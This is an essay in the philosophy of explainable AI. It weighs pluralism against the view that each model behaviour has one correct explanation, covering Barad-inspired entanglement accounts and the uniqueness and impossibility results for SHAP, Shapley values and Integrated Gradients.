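Yao defends a pluralism of compatible explanations. If one diagnostic explanation predicts that raising the applicant's savings to £3,000 will give a score of 5 and another predicts 4, the engineer can run the model, and at least one prediction will be wrong. Calling both explanations diagnostic does not reconcile them. Experiments on small networks can investigate whether two incompatible mechanisms can both pass every agreed test. Some feminist and entanglement theorists defend multiplicity differently, arguing that observers help to form what they explain.

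Yao may hardly be a pluralist by the standards of Kellert and colleagues. Ross reports that they criticised Mitchell's account of ant behaviour, which combines models based on chromosomes, colony structure and learning, because a combined picture is still a single account. Yao also recommends combining several types of explanation into a more "holistic" one. In *Scientific Pluralism*, a review of their collection, Hull quotes the editors' admission that modest pluralism is hard to tell apart from sophisticated monism.

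Stronger pluralists have the opposite problem. They need to say when two accounts conflict and when they merely differ, and Ross argues that Longino and the philosopher Hasok Chang can't do so. In their views, each research community or system of practice has its own standards of success. Longino and Chang also propose broader standards for judging the communities and systems, but Ross replies that each community would interpret those in its own way. The result is relativism, in which one approach being right never makes another wrong. Explainable AI has some protection from this, because researchers from rival schools can alter the same network and watch the same output change. They still have to agree on which alterations would test the explanation.

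### A dilemma for pluralists

Pluralism raises the question of what makes the many kinds of explanation all explanations. Rice and Rohwer (2021), in *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity*, take up a dilemma that Christopher Pincock posed in 2018. If all explanations share some essential feature, they seem to belong to one type, and pluralism looks like monism. If they share nothing, the word "explanation" has no clear content, and there is no basis for counting a heat map as an explanation but not a horoscope.

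Margaret Morrison accepts that there is no general theory of explanation, and doubts that any theory could cover causal, structural and all the other forms of scientific explanation. Rice and Rohwer object that without such a theory, scientists would have no principled way to tell explanations from non-explanations, and no account of why explanations are valuable.

Others look for a feature that all explanations share. Alexander Reutlinger proposes counterfactual dependence: an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had differed. Rice and Rohwer also put Potochnik in this group, because she thinks several kinds of explanation all provide information about causal patterns. She therefore counts as a pluralist about which pattern to seek, but as closer to a monist about what explaining is.

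Pincock argues that every explanation cites something the outcome depends on, and that the contrast in the question determines which kind of dependence is relevant. This view fits unicity well because it avoids giving several explanations of the same fact in answer to the same question. Rice and Rohwer object that it doesn't say which dependences are explanatory or why scientists value them.

Rice and Rohwer instead treat explanation as a cluster concept. A cluster concept has a list of typical features, none of which is necessary, and any of several overlapping groups of these features is enough for something to fall under the concept. Wittgenstein's example was "game". Rice and Rohwer compare seven accounts of explanation and argue that none of the features in these accounts is required of every explanation. For example, an explanation can cite a cause but doesn't have to. An ecologist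 can explain the loss of nine of Guam's twelve native bird species by citing the arrival of the brown tree snake, which is a cause. But a mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among five children because five doesn't divide 23, and this isn't a cause. Rice and Rohwer argue that an explanation doesn't have to be completely true either, since physicists explain phase transitions, such as boiling, by treating a finite system as if it had infinitely many particles.

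The cluster still excludes some things. One can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Rice and Rohwer say this case satisfies none of the sufficient groups. They also allow philosophers to add groups to the list when they identify new kinds of explanation. This makes the account less useful for judging a new AI method, because someone whose method satisfied no listed group could claim to have found a new kind of explanation.

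Shaheen (2017), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*, defends monism by arguing that people in every field use the same terms, such as "because", to express the same general concepts. The ordinary concept is imprecise, so philosophers can make it precise in several ways without showing that there are several concepts. Critics reply that anything common to all these uses must have almost no content. Shaheen disagrees, but he concedes in a footnote that he recognises two sets of explanatory concepts, one causal and one only metaphorically causal.

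Yao doesn't discuss the dilemma but in effect accepts that explanations share a common feature, since all four types identify something people could change. The strawberry example raises some doubt about that idea. The mother could buy two more strawberries, but nobody can change the fact that five doesn't divide 23.

The dilemma matters less to explainable AI than it seems, because it concerns what counts as an explanation, not how many correct explanations a behaviour has. Mathematicians can agree on what a proof is and still have many proofs of Pythagoras's theorem. Likewise, the number of definitions of explanation doesn't settle whether unicity holds.

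### Criteria that hold across methods

Researchers may still be able to hold different kinds of explanation to common standards. *How can we trust opaque systems?* proposes two, one of which is explanatory robustness. It requires different methods with the same goal to agree. Suppose z is the applicant's data and the bank's decision, and E₁(z) and E₂(z) are two methods' explanations of it, converted into the same format. Then d(E₁(z), E₂(z)) must be less than ε, where d measures the difference between the explanations and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. For example, one method might assign 50% of the influence to savings, 30% to credit history and 20% to the loan, while another assigns 45%, 35% and 20%. If d is the largest difference for any feature, it equals five percentage points, so the methods agree within a tolerance of ten.

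Agreement alone is too easy to achieve. Two useless methods that always gave each feature a third of the influence would agree about every applicant. The proposal therefore also requires that clearly different cases receive different explanations, with some exceptions allowed.

The other standard, explanation method robustness, applies similar demands to each method on its own. A method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Researchers would check each method for this before comparing those that pass.

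Popular methods often fail these tests. *How can we trust opaque systems?* cites experiments in which many heat maps for trained image networks closely resembled those for untrained networks with random parameters. In other experiments, adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of heat map even though the network's prediction stayed the same. In some studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed with each other.

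These standards still allow some pluralism because they apply only to methods with the same goal. The applicant's letter doesn't have to match the engineer's diagnosis of the whole model. But if two methods with the same goal each pass the individual test and still contradict each other, the proposal is to trust neither. This is in tension with the paper's "strongly pluralist stance", which allows rival explanations of one phenomenon to be valuable. The proposal also depends heavily on what counts as the same goal. Two SHAP settings that fill in missing features from different groups of applicants could count as one method giving unstable results, or as two methods answering different questions. A developer who can redefine the goal after seeing a disagreement can never fail the test, so researchers should state the goal beforehand.

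*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* argues that explanation methods rest on different assumptions about whether explanations exist independently of people and how anyone could know them, so using one method to validate another may be difficult or even meaningless. It assigns four related methods for making heat maps to four different philosophical paradigms. But it bases these assignments largely on how the original papers justified the methods, and it accepts that later work may justify them differently. Two heat maps of the same photograph can also conflict over which pixels mattered, regardless of what the methods' inventors believed about explanation.

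The more serious limitation is that methods can agree and still be wrong. The proposal borrows the biologist Richard Levins's saying that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", but this applies only if the methods' errors are independent. In the earlier network, nodes A and B each copy the input. Two search methods that both examine A first and stop at the first circuit that passes will agree that the signal runs through A, and both will miss B.

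## The case that explanations arise from entanglement

Pluralists like Yao think that people choose the question and the model determines the answer. A more radical group of writers rejects that division. They hold that the people who ask, and the instruments they use, help to form the thing they are asking about. Their arguments come from feminist philosophy of science and from quantum mechanics.

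### Knowledge from somewhere

Donna Haraway, a founding figure in feminist studies of science, objected to scientists who write as though they saw the world from no particular place, which she called the "god trick". She argued instead that knowledge is situated, meaning that people always know things from a particular social and historical position. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, applied this idea to feature attribution. They note that researchers introducing a new method often call its mathematical properties "desirable" without saying to whom or for what. They cite one user study in which SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, and another in which its explanations matched human intuition well. A universal benchmark would favour whichever of these purposes its designers had in mind.

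This view still allows some accounts to be better than others. Hancox-Li and Kumar say one account can be "less false" than another, even if nobody can speak of truth. They also report an argument that people with the least power are better placed to give an accurate account of the world. In lending, for example, rejected applicants who compare their cases might spot a pattern that the bank's analysts never looked for.

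A believer in unicity can accept most of this, since it concerns which questions people ask and what they notice. Hancox-Li and Kumar go further by treating the object of knowledge as an active partner in a conversation. They mention the geneticist Barbara McClintock. Evelyn Fox Keller credited McClintock's insight into maize to her willingness to erode the boundary between herself and the plants. That may well explain how McClintock learned about maize, but the maize had the same genes before she studied it.

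Other researchers have applied these ideas to design. Morreale and colleagues report that Nicenboim and colleagues want to replace explainability with a shared understanding between humans and machines, and that they reject a single correct explanation. Klumbytė and colleagues want marginalised people to help make explanations. In *Matters of Explanation*, Klumbytė and Draude (2025) present an artwork and a paper prototype of a pinball machine from a workshop on explaining language models through physical objects. They argue that understanding emerges as people handle materials. That is plausible as a claim about learning, but a pinball machine could give people a vivid but false idea of how a language model works.

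### Barad's agential realism

Barad makes a stronger claim about what exists as well as who knows it. Barad's 2003 essay, *Posthumanist Performativity*, draws on an experiment with light. When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms bright and dark bands on a screen, as waves would. If physicists change the apparatus to detect which slit each particle of light goes through, the bands disappear. The two results seem to conflict, since a wave passes through both slits and a particle through only one.

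Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum physics, responded with the principle of complementarity. Each description fits a particular experimental arrangement, and no single arrangement supports both. He treated position and momentum in the same way. Measuring position requires an apparatus with fixed parts, such as a ruler nailed to a table, while measuring momentum requires parts that can move. The same parts cannot be both fixed and movable, so the two concepts never have an exact meaning at the same time.

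Barad extends this into a general account of reality called agential realism. In it, the basic units of the world are "phenomena", each of which includes both what someone observes and the means of observing it. Barad speaks of "intra-action" instead of "interaction" because things must already exist to interact, whereas observer and observed become distinct only through their intra-action. The agential cut is the boundary that a particular arrangement draws between them. The original slits and the modified apparatus make different cuts, which let physicists speak of a wave in the first case and a particle in the second.

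An apparatus in this sense includes laboratory equipment and the practices that give a measurement its meaning, and it has no fixed boundary. *Re-Imagining HCI* (2020) applies Barad's ideas to the design of computer systems and gives different scientific traditions and their measuring tools as examples of agential cuts. Barad doesn't think this makes results arbitrary. Within a phenomenon, the cut separates a cause (the measured object) from an effect (the mark it leaves on the instrument), and "objectivity means being accountable to marks on bodies".

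Barad also uses diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves that produces the bands, as a method of reading. When waves from the two slits meet, they reinforce each other where they arrive in step and cancel where they are exactly out of step. If each slit alone sends a wave of height 1 to a point on the screen, the combined wave can reach a height of 2 or disappear. Because brightness depends on the square of the height, a point with a brightness of 1 from either slit alone can have a brightness of 4 with both open, or go dark. A diffractive reader reads several texts or explanations through one another and notes where they reinforce or contradict each other. The method has no set procedure. *Towards A Diffractive Analysis of Prompt-Based Generative AI* (2024) describes an open reading of data alongside other materials, which may include personal experience.

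### Lens, mirror and interference pattern

Morreale and colleagues applied agential realism to explainable AI in a paper for CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They find three assumptions in mainstream work: that the thing to be explained exists inside the model, that researchers can discover at least some of it, and that the researchers and their tools have a negligible effect on it. They call this an immanent view because it treats meaning as already present in the model.

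They then compare three "optics", or ways of thinking about how a tool produces knowledge, and write equations for each. Two of them, refraction and reflection, assume that there was something definite to see. In refraction, the tool is a lens. It yields a representation almost identical to the model, and a person reads the explanation from that representation. In reflection, the tool is a mirror that distorts. The representation depends on the tool as well as the model, and the person's perspective distorts it further, so the explanation falls short of an ideal one.

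Four equations describe diffraction. The first combines the model with a tool, a person and a context to generate a configuration, and changing the tool, person or context generates a different one. The second adds up the configurations that a particular agential cut includes, which gives an interference pattern. In the third, a person interprets this pattern to produce the explanation. The fourth represents how the person changes in the process. For example, a loan officer who has compared several explanations of a refusal might read the next one differently. Morreale and colleagues conclude that explanations emerge from all these elements together rather than being found ready-made, so any explanation is one among others.

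The equations are less radical than this conclusion. The tool, the person and the context each have an index that changes between configurations, but the model has none, so it stays the same in all of them. The first equation also appears to give a single result for each combination of the four elements, which a believer in unicity could accept. Morreale and colleagues offer the equations as another way to engage with their ideas, so the notation may simply be loose. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could write the first equation without something on the model's side that stays the same.

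### Heat maps, SHAP and "Michael Jordan"

Morreale and colleagues see saliency maps, the heat maps that show which pixels influenced an image classifier, as refractive. People who use them assume that the important parts of the image were important to the model all along and that the map only displays them. They see SHAP as reflective, because its account of each feature's contribution simplifies the model's reasoning. But they also mention that people take SHAP values for the one correct attribution, and for those people SHAP is refractive. Whether a method is refractive or reflective therefore seems to depend on the user at least as much as on the method. For example, a researcher who publishes a heat map with a warning about its settings is treating it as reflective.

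Morreale and colleagues criticize circuits most strongly. In some recent work, researchers replace a language model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret, which gives them a replacement model that only approximates the original. They then prune the graph of connections and group related features under a label. Morreale and colleagues call such labelled patterns "approximations of approximations". They give the example of a group of features that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) labelled "Michael Jordan", some of which respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Michael Jordan.

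That is a good reason to doubt the label, but it presupposes realism, because it compares the label with what the features respond to and finds a mismatch. If the group had acquired its meaning only when the researchers named it, the label could not have been wrong. The label may also be right despite the mismatch, since a network could represent Jordan through a combination of features, none of them specific to him, such as one for people called Michael and another for famous surnames beginning with J. Researchers could test this by altering the whole group at once and checking whether the change impairs the model's ability to identify Jordan in particular.

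Morreale and colleagues also compare simplified models with what the philosopher Jean Baudrillard called simulacra, copies without an original. They say that the original model vanishes when researchers force it into a form people can interpret. But the original network is still on disk, and researchers can run it next to the replacement and count how often the two disagree. Some work on circuits, such as the work on curve detectors, doesn't use a replacement.

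Morreale and colleagues answer that there is no stable "edge detector" neuron, only an activation that people connect with edges through prior knowledge and technical conventions. The name certainly depends on such knowledge and conventions, but they wouldn't explain why the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues built by hand behaved much like the originals.

### Human and machine abstractions

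Morreale and colleagues suspect that these problems have a deeper cause, which the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi calls incommensurability. On her view, human and machine abstractions share no common standard for comparing them. In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and with no records of human games. It reached superhuman strength within days. Fazi argues that it succeeded because it played differently from a human, and that deep learning builds abstractions that people can't adequately represent and that don't need such a representation. If so, people who examine a model's internal workings might find nothing they could translate into human terms.

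This argument fits badly with agential realism. Fazi argues that computational systems have a kind of autonomy, with abstractions of their own that don't depend on human access, whereas Barad denies that anything is determinate outside an intra-action. If Fazi is right, researchers can reasonably look for structure inside the model, but they are mistaken to expect that they can read it. Showing people several explanations instead of one wouldn't make that structure any easier to read.

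Incommensurability also faces an objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson. He argued that if we could translate nothing of an alien way of conceiving the world, we would have no grounds for recognising it as one. Shane Denson raised this objection in a commentary on Fazi's later work. Fazi replied in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that language models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to the world outside. This may show that a model's representations differ from ours, but not that people can't learn to describe them. Experiments can partly settle how many of them people can describe, and the curve detectors suggest that people can describe at least some.

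### An interface for sacred music

Morreale and colleagues want interfaces to contrast several explanations, show the choices behind each, and keep disagreement visible. They build on the "diffractive interfaces" of Giaccardi and colleagues, which let people move between different ways of measuring and representing a forest. Their own design is speculative and explains the output of a text-to-music system.

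In one scenario, a developer wants to know how the system has learned the concept "sacred". The developer generates a piece from a prompt such as "a string quartet for a sacred ceremony", then makes small changes, like replacing "sacred" with "religious" or muting the tracks in the training catalogue that come from a certain region. Several users annotate how the sacred quality changes between versions. Someone who compares all the annotations might notice that organs and choirs appear only when the catalogue includes music from one region, which could reveal that the catalogue perpetuates a colonial notion of sacred music.

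That would be well worth knowing, but the developer would learn it from an ordinary controlled comparison, by changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed and listening for the difference. The organs would depend on the catalogue whether or not anyone annotated the results. The users' judgement that organs sound sacred does depend on who is listening. Muting part of the catalogue also presumably means retraining the system without it, so the developer would be comparing different models.

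Another scenario deals more directly with sanitised explanations. A musician trains probes, small classifiers that look for musical concepts in the system's internal values. One probe confidently labels a string passage as the main melody, another labels it as accompaniment, and a third detects background texture. The interface shows the musician this conflict instead of an average, and the musician may respond by redefining the concepts. Showing the conflict is more honest than averaging the results, but it doesn't make all three probes right. A musician who redefines the concepts implicitly accepts this.

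Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is primarily conceptual and that they present no full empirical study. They have not turned their design ideas into working guidelines or evaluated them. The method has had some use in music. *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* (2026) describes two musicians who recorded five performances with AI instruments, wrote reflections on control and agency, and read these diffractively, which gave them a vocabulary for their practice. This is evidence about how performers experience an instrument, whereas a bank's engineer would need evidence about what the model computes.

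### Answering for what a cut leaves out

Every cut excludes something, and Barad thinks people have a responsibility to contest these exclusions. Morreale and colleagues apply this to researchers. Researchers who believe they only reveal what is inside a model can treat their work as ethically neutral, but if their choices help make the explanation, they are responsible for what those choices leave out. For example, if a bank explains refusals using only features that applicants can change, its letters will be practical but will never mention age, even if age counted heavily in the decision.

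Morreale and colleagues also ask who defines a valid explanation, and whether the people affected can do anything with one. Showing a refused applicant how the model works achieves little if she has no power to challenge the decision. They also want readers to consider who funds the research, and note that a few institutions dominate mechanistic interpretability. By that standard, it is relevant that all three of them work at Sony AI. Sony also owns a large music business, and in one of the paper's scenarios a lawyer wants to find out which training song most influenced a generated one.

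The ethical claim is the most persuasive part of Morreale and colleagues' paper, and it doesn't need the metaphysics. A newspaper editor is responsible for what a story omits, even though she didn't cause the events. In one respect the metaphysics undermines the claim, because they describe responsibility as fluid and collectively produced, and reject the idea that anyone can divide it cleanly among the parts of an entanglement. A bank could cite this to avoid telling an applicant whom to complain to. Morreale and colleagues do hold researchers accountable for exclusions, but that requires identifying what the researchers contributed.

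### Does the physics carry over?

Barad says that extending Bohr's ideas beyond the laboratory is not an analogy, and argues that nothing justifies confining them there. The case therefore depends on the physics more than it would if the ideas were used as a metaphor. On the more usual reading of Bohr, atoms and instruments exist before they interact, and experimenters choose the experiment but don't influence its result. Quantum mechanics doesn't require Barad's reading either. In David Bohm's version of the theory, which makes the same predictions, particles have definite positions at all times.

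Everth and Gurney (2022), in *Emergent Realities*, raise a problem of scale. When a quantum system becomes entangled with the vast number of particles around it, a process called decoherence, effects like the bands on the screen fade and objects behave as separate things with definite properties. A defender of Barad can reply that the entanglement has only spread too widely for anyone to notice. Even so, a bank's computer still behaves like a separate thing in every way that matters to a loan decision. Holzhey (2021), in *Emergence that Matters and Emergent Irrelevance*, similarly argues that the fundamental ontology physics suggests has no political relevance.

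Even as an analogy, the comparison with neural networks is weak. Complementarity depends on experiments that exclude each other, but a researcher can record every value in a network during a single run, then compute a heat map, SHAP values and a circuit for that same run. Interference doesn't carry over well either. Waves cancel because a crest and a trough have opposite signs. If one heat map gives a pixel an importance of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, a researcher can average the numbers or report the gap, but nothing in the two maps determines how they should interfere. Morreale and colleagues write a sum over configurations without giving a rule for adding one explanation to another.

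The best reply is to drop the physics and keep Bohr's point that "position" has no exact meaning until someone fixes a ruler to a table. Likewise, "the importance of her savings" has no exact meaning until someone says how to calculate a score without them. *On the Dubious Merit of Ontologizing Bohr* suggests a different way to rely less on metaphysics, by turning to Maurice Merleau-Ponty's phenomenology, a philosophy that starts from lived experience.

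The point about meaning is correct, but as with the choice of settings in SHAP, it doesn't rule out unicity relative to each procedure. Barad writes that "there is no conflict" between the results of the wave and particle experiments, because they belong to different intra-actions. By the same reasoning, explanations from different tools would never contradict each other, so Barad's account would leave fewer incompatible explanations to count against unicity.

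### Can such an explanation be false?

A theory of explanation should let the refused applicant call a letter false if it attributes the refusal to her postcode, which the bank's formula never uses. Barad's theory can do that, because an engineer can change the postcode and find that the score stays the same, and anyone can repeat the test. With that apparatus in place, the result is as determinate as the bands on the screen.

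Barad's position on the letter before anyone has run the test is less clear. A realist would say the letter was false from the start, and Barad can agree, because Barad holds that intra-actions need not involve humans. On this view, the bank's computer produced a determinate result when it calculated the score, before anyone ran an explainer. But if the computation was already determinate, the model contained something to explain, which is the first of the three assumptions that Morreale and colleagues reject.

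Arguments that explanations arise from entanglement tend to confuse an explanation with what it explains. An explanation is a simplification that suits somebody, so it makes sense to say that it emerges when a person with a tool and a purpose produces it. It doesn't follow that the computation emerges in the same way. When a bank writes to an applicant to explain a model's decision, the letter is new, but the model's rule giving three points for every £1,000 of savings existed before anyone wrote to her.

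### Convergence and borrowed evidence

Morreale and colleagues say that candidate explanations gain credibility where different methods repeatedly converge. A realist can easily explain this, since methods with independent errors probably agree because of something in the model. Without an independent model, it is less clear why the methods agree. The cause could be the shared habits of the people using them. For example, five annotators with the same musical training might all agree that organs sound sacred.

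An entanglement theorist can answer that convergence marks a pattern that persists across many changes of tool, person and context, and that objectivity is just this persistence. But to tell a stable pattern from a shared habit, researchers have to vary the model too, as they did when they compared heat maps for trained and random networks. They then treat the model as a separate factor, which Barad permits because a cut creates a local separation in which the object acts as the cause. So in practice, the entanglement theorist and the realist would run the same experiment.

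Reading methods through one another can still be useful. Morreale and colleagues suggest that reading a saliency map alongside a perturbation analysis may draw attention to features that neither would have singled out alone. In the network where nodes A and B each copy the input, A by itself passes the circuit test, but silencing A changes nothing. Together, the two results point to node B, which was part of the network before either test.

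Morreale and colleagues also cite experiments in which Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations of small networks, and take the results as confirmation that different interpretations emerge from different entanglements. The experiments are awkward evidence for this view, because Méloux and colleagues could count rival explanations only by holding a network fixed and checking each candidate against the same tests, which treats the network as an independent object.

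Critics can fairly reply that they may argue from their opponents' premises. If researchers assume an independent network and a fixed standard and still find several explanations, unicity fails for that standard even on its own assumptions. That result does not support the further claim that observers help bring explanations into being, and a realist can respond by looking for a stricter standard.

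The experiments don't match Bohr's case closely either. His two results came from two experimental arrangements, whereas Morreale and colleagues stress that a single method produced the incompatible explanations. They could say that each choice of which values in a unit count as 0 and which as 1 is a separate cut, and that is probably the closest fit between Barad's ideas and a neural network. Researchers can only learn whether stricter tests would rule out all but one of those choices by experimenting on the network.

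## Whether axioms single out one feature attribution

The theorem that singles out Shapley values starts from axioms, meaning properties any reasonable attribution should have. If the theorem settled which attribution is correct, any attribution for Alice's rejected loan application that differed from her exact Shapley values would be wrong.

### The formula and the theorem

The Shapley formula treats features as players who join a game one at a time. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are switched on. With d features in total, feature i receives

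φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the amount that feature i adds when it joins the features in S. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features, that share is ½ for each of the two orders.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The paper covers additive attributions, which start with a base value (the output with every feature absent) and add one number for each feature that is present. Six existing methods, including LIME, have this form. The paper sets out three axioms. Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to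 get zero. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to the output in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the second is no lower.

According to their theorem, the Shapley values are the only additive attribution that satisfies all three axioms. They concluded that additive methods that don't produce Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

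### A missing axiom

The theorem is false as printed. Earlier proofs about Shapley values also assumed symmetry, the axiom that two features with the same effect get the same credit. Lundberg and Lee left it out because they thought it followed from consistency.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows by counterexample that local accuracy, missingness and consistency do not single out one feature attribution. Suppose a model's output is 0 with two features off, 1 with either one on and 3 with both on. The Shapley values are 1.5 each. If an analyst instead always adds feature 2 before feature 1 and credits each with the resulting change in output, feature 2 gets 1 and feature 1 gets 2, although the two have identical effects. This rule satisfies all three axioms for every model, and so does the rule with the opposite order.

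Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already published a similar counterexample, in which adding features in a fixed order gives nearly all the credit for a product of three features to the last one added. Van Batenburg adds a full proof of a repaired theorem, which keeps local accuracy and missingness but applies consistency and symmetry only to features present in the input. Without that restriction, symmetry can clash with missingness. An absent feature must get zero, so a present feature with the same effect would also have to get zero, and the attributions would no longer add up to the output. Van Batenburg also corrects the weights in the printed formula. In one example with three features, one absent, the printed weights gave attributions that added up to 1 when the output was 2.

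The repair makes little difference to people who use SHAP, because exact Shapley values already satisfy symmetry, but it adds an assumption to the case for uniqueness. Most people would accept symmetry, but someone who thinks a long credit history helps people build savings might have a reason to let credit history join first. The correction has been slow to spread, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still gives the theorem without symmetry.

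### How to switch off a feature

Even the repaired theorem applies only after someone defines v(S), which means choosing a rule for filling in the absent features. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this when they say the attribution is unique "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given rule for turning a list of present features into an input the model can process.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare several such rules. With conditional expectations, the analyst averages the model's output over the people in the data who share the applicant's known values. With a baseline, the analyst replaces each absent value with that of one chosen reference input. With a random baseline, the analyst draws many reference inputs from the data and averages the results, much as in the SHAP runs for Alice.

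Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so they suggest treating the features as independent, which gives the random-baseline calculation. The two rules agree if the features are independent, but in most data they are not. For example, people with long credit histories tend to have more savings. "SHAP" therefore refers to at least two different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

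Their clearest example is a model that takes two numbers, x and y, returns y squared and ignores x. The data contain three kinds of input.

| Input (x, y) | Frequency | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Very rare | 25 |
| (1, 1) | Almost half | 1 |
| (1, 2) | Almost half | 4 |

Suppose an analyst explains the output for (5, 5) with conditional expectations. With both features off, the expected output is the average over the data, about 2.5. Switching on x means looking only at inputs where x is 5. The only such input is (5, 5), so the expected output jumps to 25. Switching on y has the same effect. Whichever feature the analyst switches on first adds about 22.5, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x and y about 11.25 each, even though the model never uses x.

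With a baseline of (1, 1), the output starts at 1. Changing x to 5 leaves the output at 1, and then changing y to its input value raises the output to 25. In either order, y gets 24 and x gets 0. The same method gives the results for the other baselines.

| Rule for absent features | Output with both off | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectations | About 2.5 | About 11.25 | About 11.25 |
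| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Baseline (1, 2) | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Random baseline | About 2.5 | 0 | About 22.5 |

The random baseline and the conditional expectations divide the same total, but the random baseline assigns all of it to y, so the starting point can't be the only source of disagreement.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional expectations also gave credit to the other seven. The method is also fragile, because adding a tiny amount of noise to the data can give all the features equal credit without any change to the model. This happens when no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, so any one value identifies the patient. Analysts can avoid this by averaging over patients with similar values, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear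 rule for how similar the values should be.

### Rival answers or different questions

The two results for x are answers to different questions. Conditional expectations measure how much someone learns about the output from finding out that x is 5, which is a lot because y is always 5 when x is 5 in these data. The baseline measures how much the output depends on the value of x that goes into the model, and it doesn't depend on that value at all. Both numbers are correct, so each question can still have a single correct answer. Sarpong and Commey generalize this to the principle that disagreement between attributions made under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model".

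Reporting both numbers as the contribution of x can mislead people. Suppose postcodes predict savings in the bank's data. An attribution with conditional expectations could then attribute part of an applicant's refusal to her postcode, although the bank's formula never uses postcodes. She would naturally but wrongly conclude from a letter based on this attribution that the bank had judged her by her address. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a feature it is supposed to ignore.

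Conditional expectations have the advantage of avoiding input combinations that never occur in the data, such as the (5, 1) used in the baseline calculation. A complicated model may behave oddly on such inputs. This is a good reason to be careful with baselines, but it doesn't justify saying that the model uses x.

Choosing a baseline also means choosing a contrast. The bank's simple formula was 3 × savings + 2 × years of credit history − loan amount. With the neighbour as the baseline, the refused applicant's savings get an attribution of −6. With the cousin as the baseline, the applicant's credit history gets −4. All other features get 0 in both cases. These are the pluralist's two explanations in numerical form, and each is the only Shapley attribution for its comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches the applicant on anything she can't change, so that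 only features she can change receive any attribution, but this hides any effect of her age.

Unicity is harder to defend when two methods share a baseline and still disagree. Suppose a model returns (a + b)³, the input is a = 5 and b = 1, and the baseline is zero for both. The output rises from 0 to 216. Shapley values give 170 to a and 46 to b. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. It gives 180 to a and 36 to b.

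Alone, a would produce 125 and b would produce 1. The remaining 90 arises only because both are present. The Shapley formula splits it equally, 45 each, while Integrated Gradients gives 55 to a and 35 to b.

Each method has its own uniqueness theorem, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that the two lists of axioms differ in one place. The list for Shapley values with a baseline requires that raising a feature never reduces its credit if the output never falls as that feature rises. The list for Integrated Gradients requires credit to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on their sum, which is why Integrated Gradients divides the 216 in the ratio 5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi find this division slightly more principled in the example, but they don't claim that it shows which method is better in general.

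No experiment on the model could show whether 170 or 180 is correct, because both calculations already use the right output for every input. Asking how much of the 90 belongs to a is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. A defender of unicity can correctly say that each list of axioms is a separate standard with one correct answer, but this makes unicity much less interesting, because whoever picks the axioms has already decided how to divide the 90.

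### What an attribution reveals about a model

Even if everyone agreed on one method and one baseline, users could still draw the wrong conclusions from the result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A linear method, in the paper's sense, handles each feature separately if the model merely adds up separate effects.

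Models with one feature illustrate the problem. Suppose an applicant has £1,000 in savings and the baseline is no savings. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range and goes on rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 1.5 at £500, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at £1,000. Completeness gives savings an attribution of 1 in both models. But saving a little more would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second, so she can't tell from the attribution whether to save more.

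Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any attribution and any behaviour near the input. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, it contains a model with that attribution and that behaviour. They describe the user as running a test, for example of whether the output rises or falls as savings increase. The test's sensitivity is how reliably it detects one kind of model, and its specificity is how reliably it recognises the other. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

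specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

when one counts the worst case among the possible models. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so the attribution offers no guaranteed improvement on guessing. The proof requires a baseline that includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and a class of models that can represent simple functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks in ordinary use generally meet these conditions.

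SHAP values can still be very informative despite a worst-case result, for example when the user knows that the model is linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems in more typical cases. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether small changes in it mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both tasks. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

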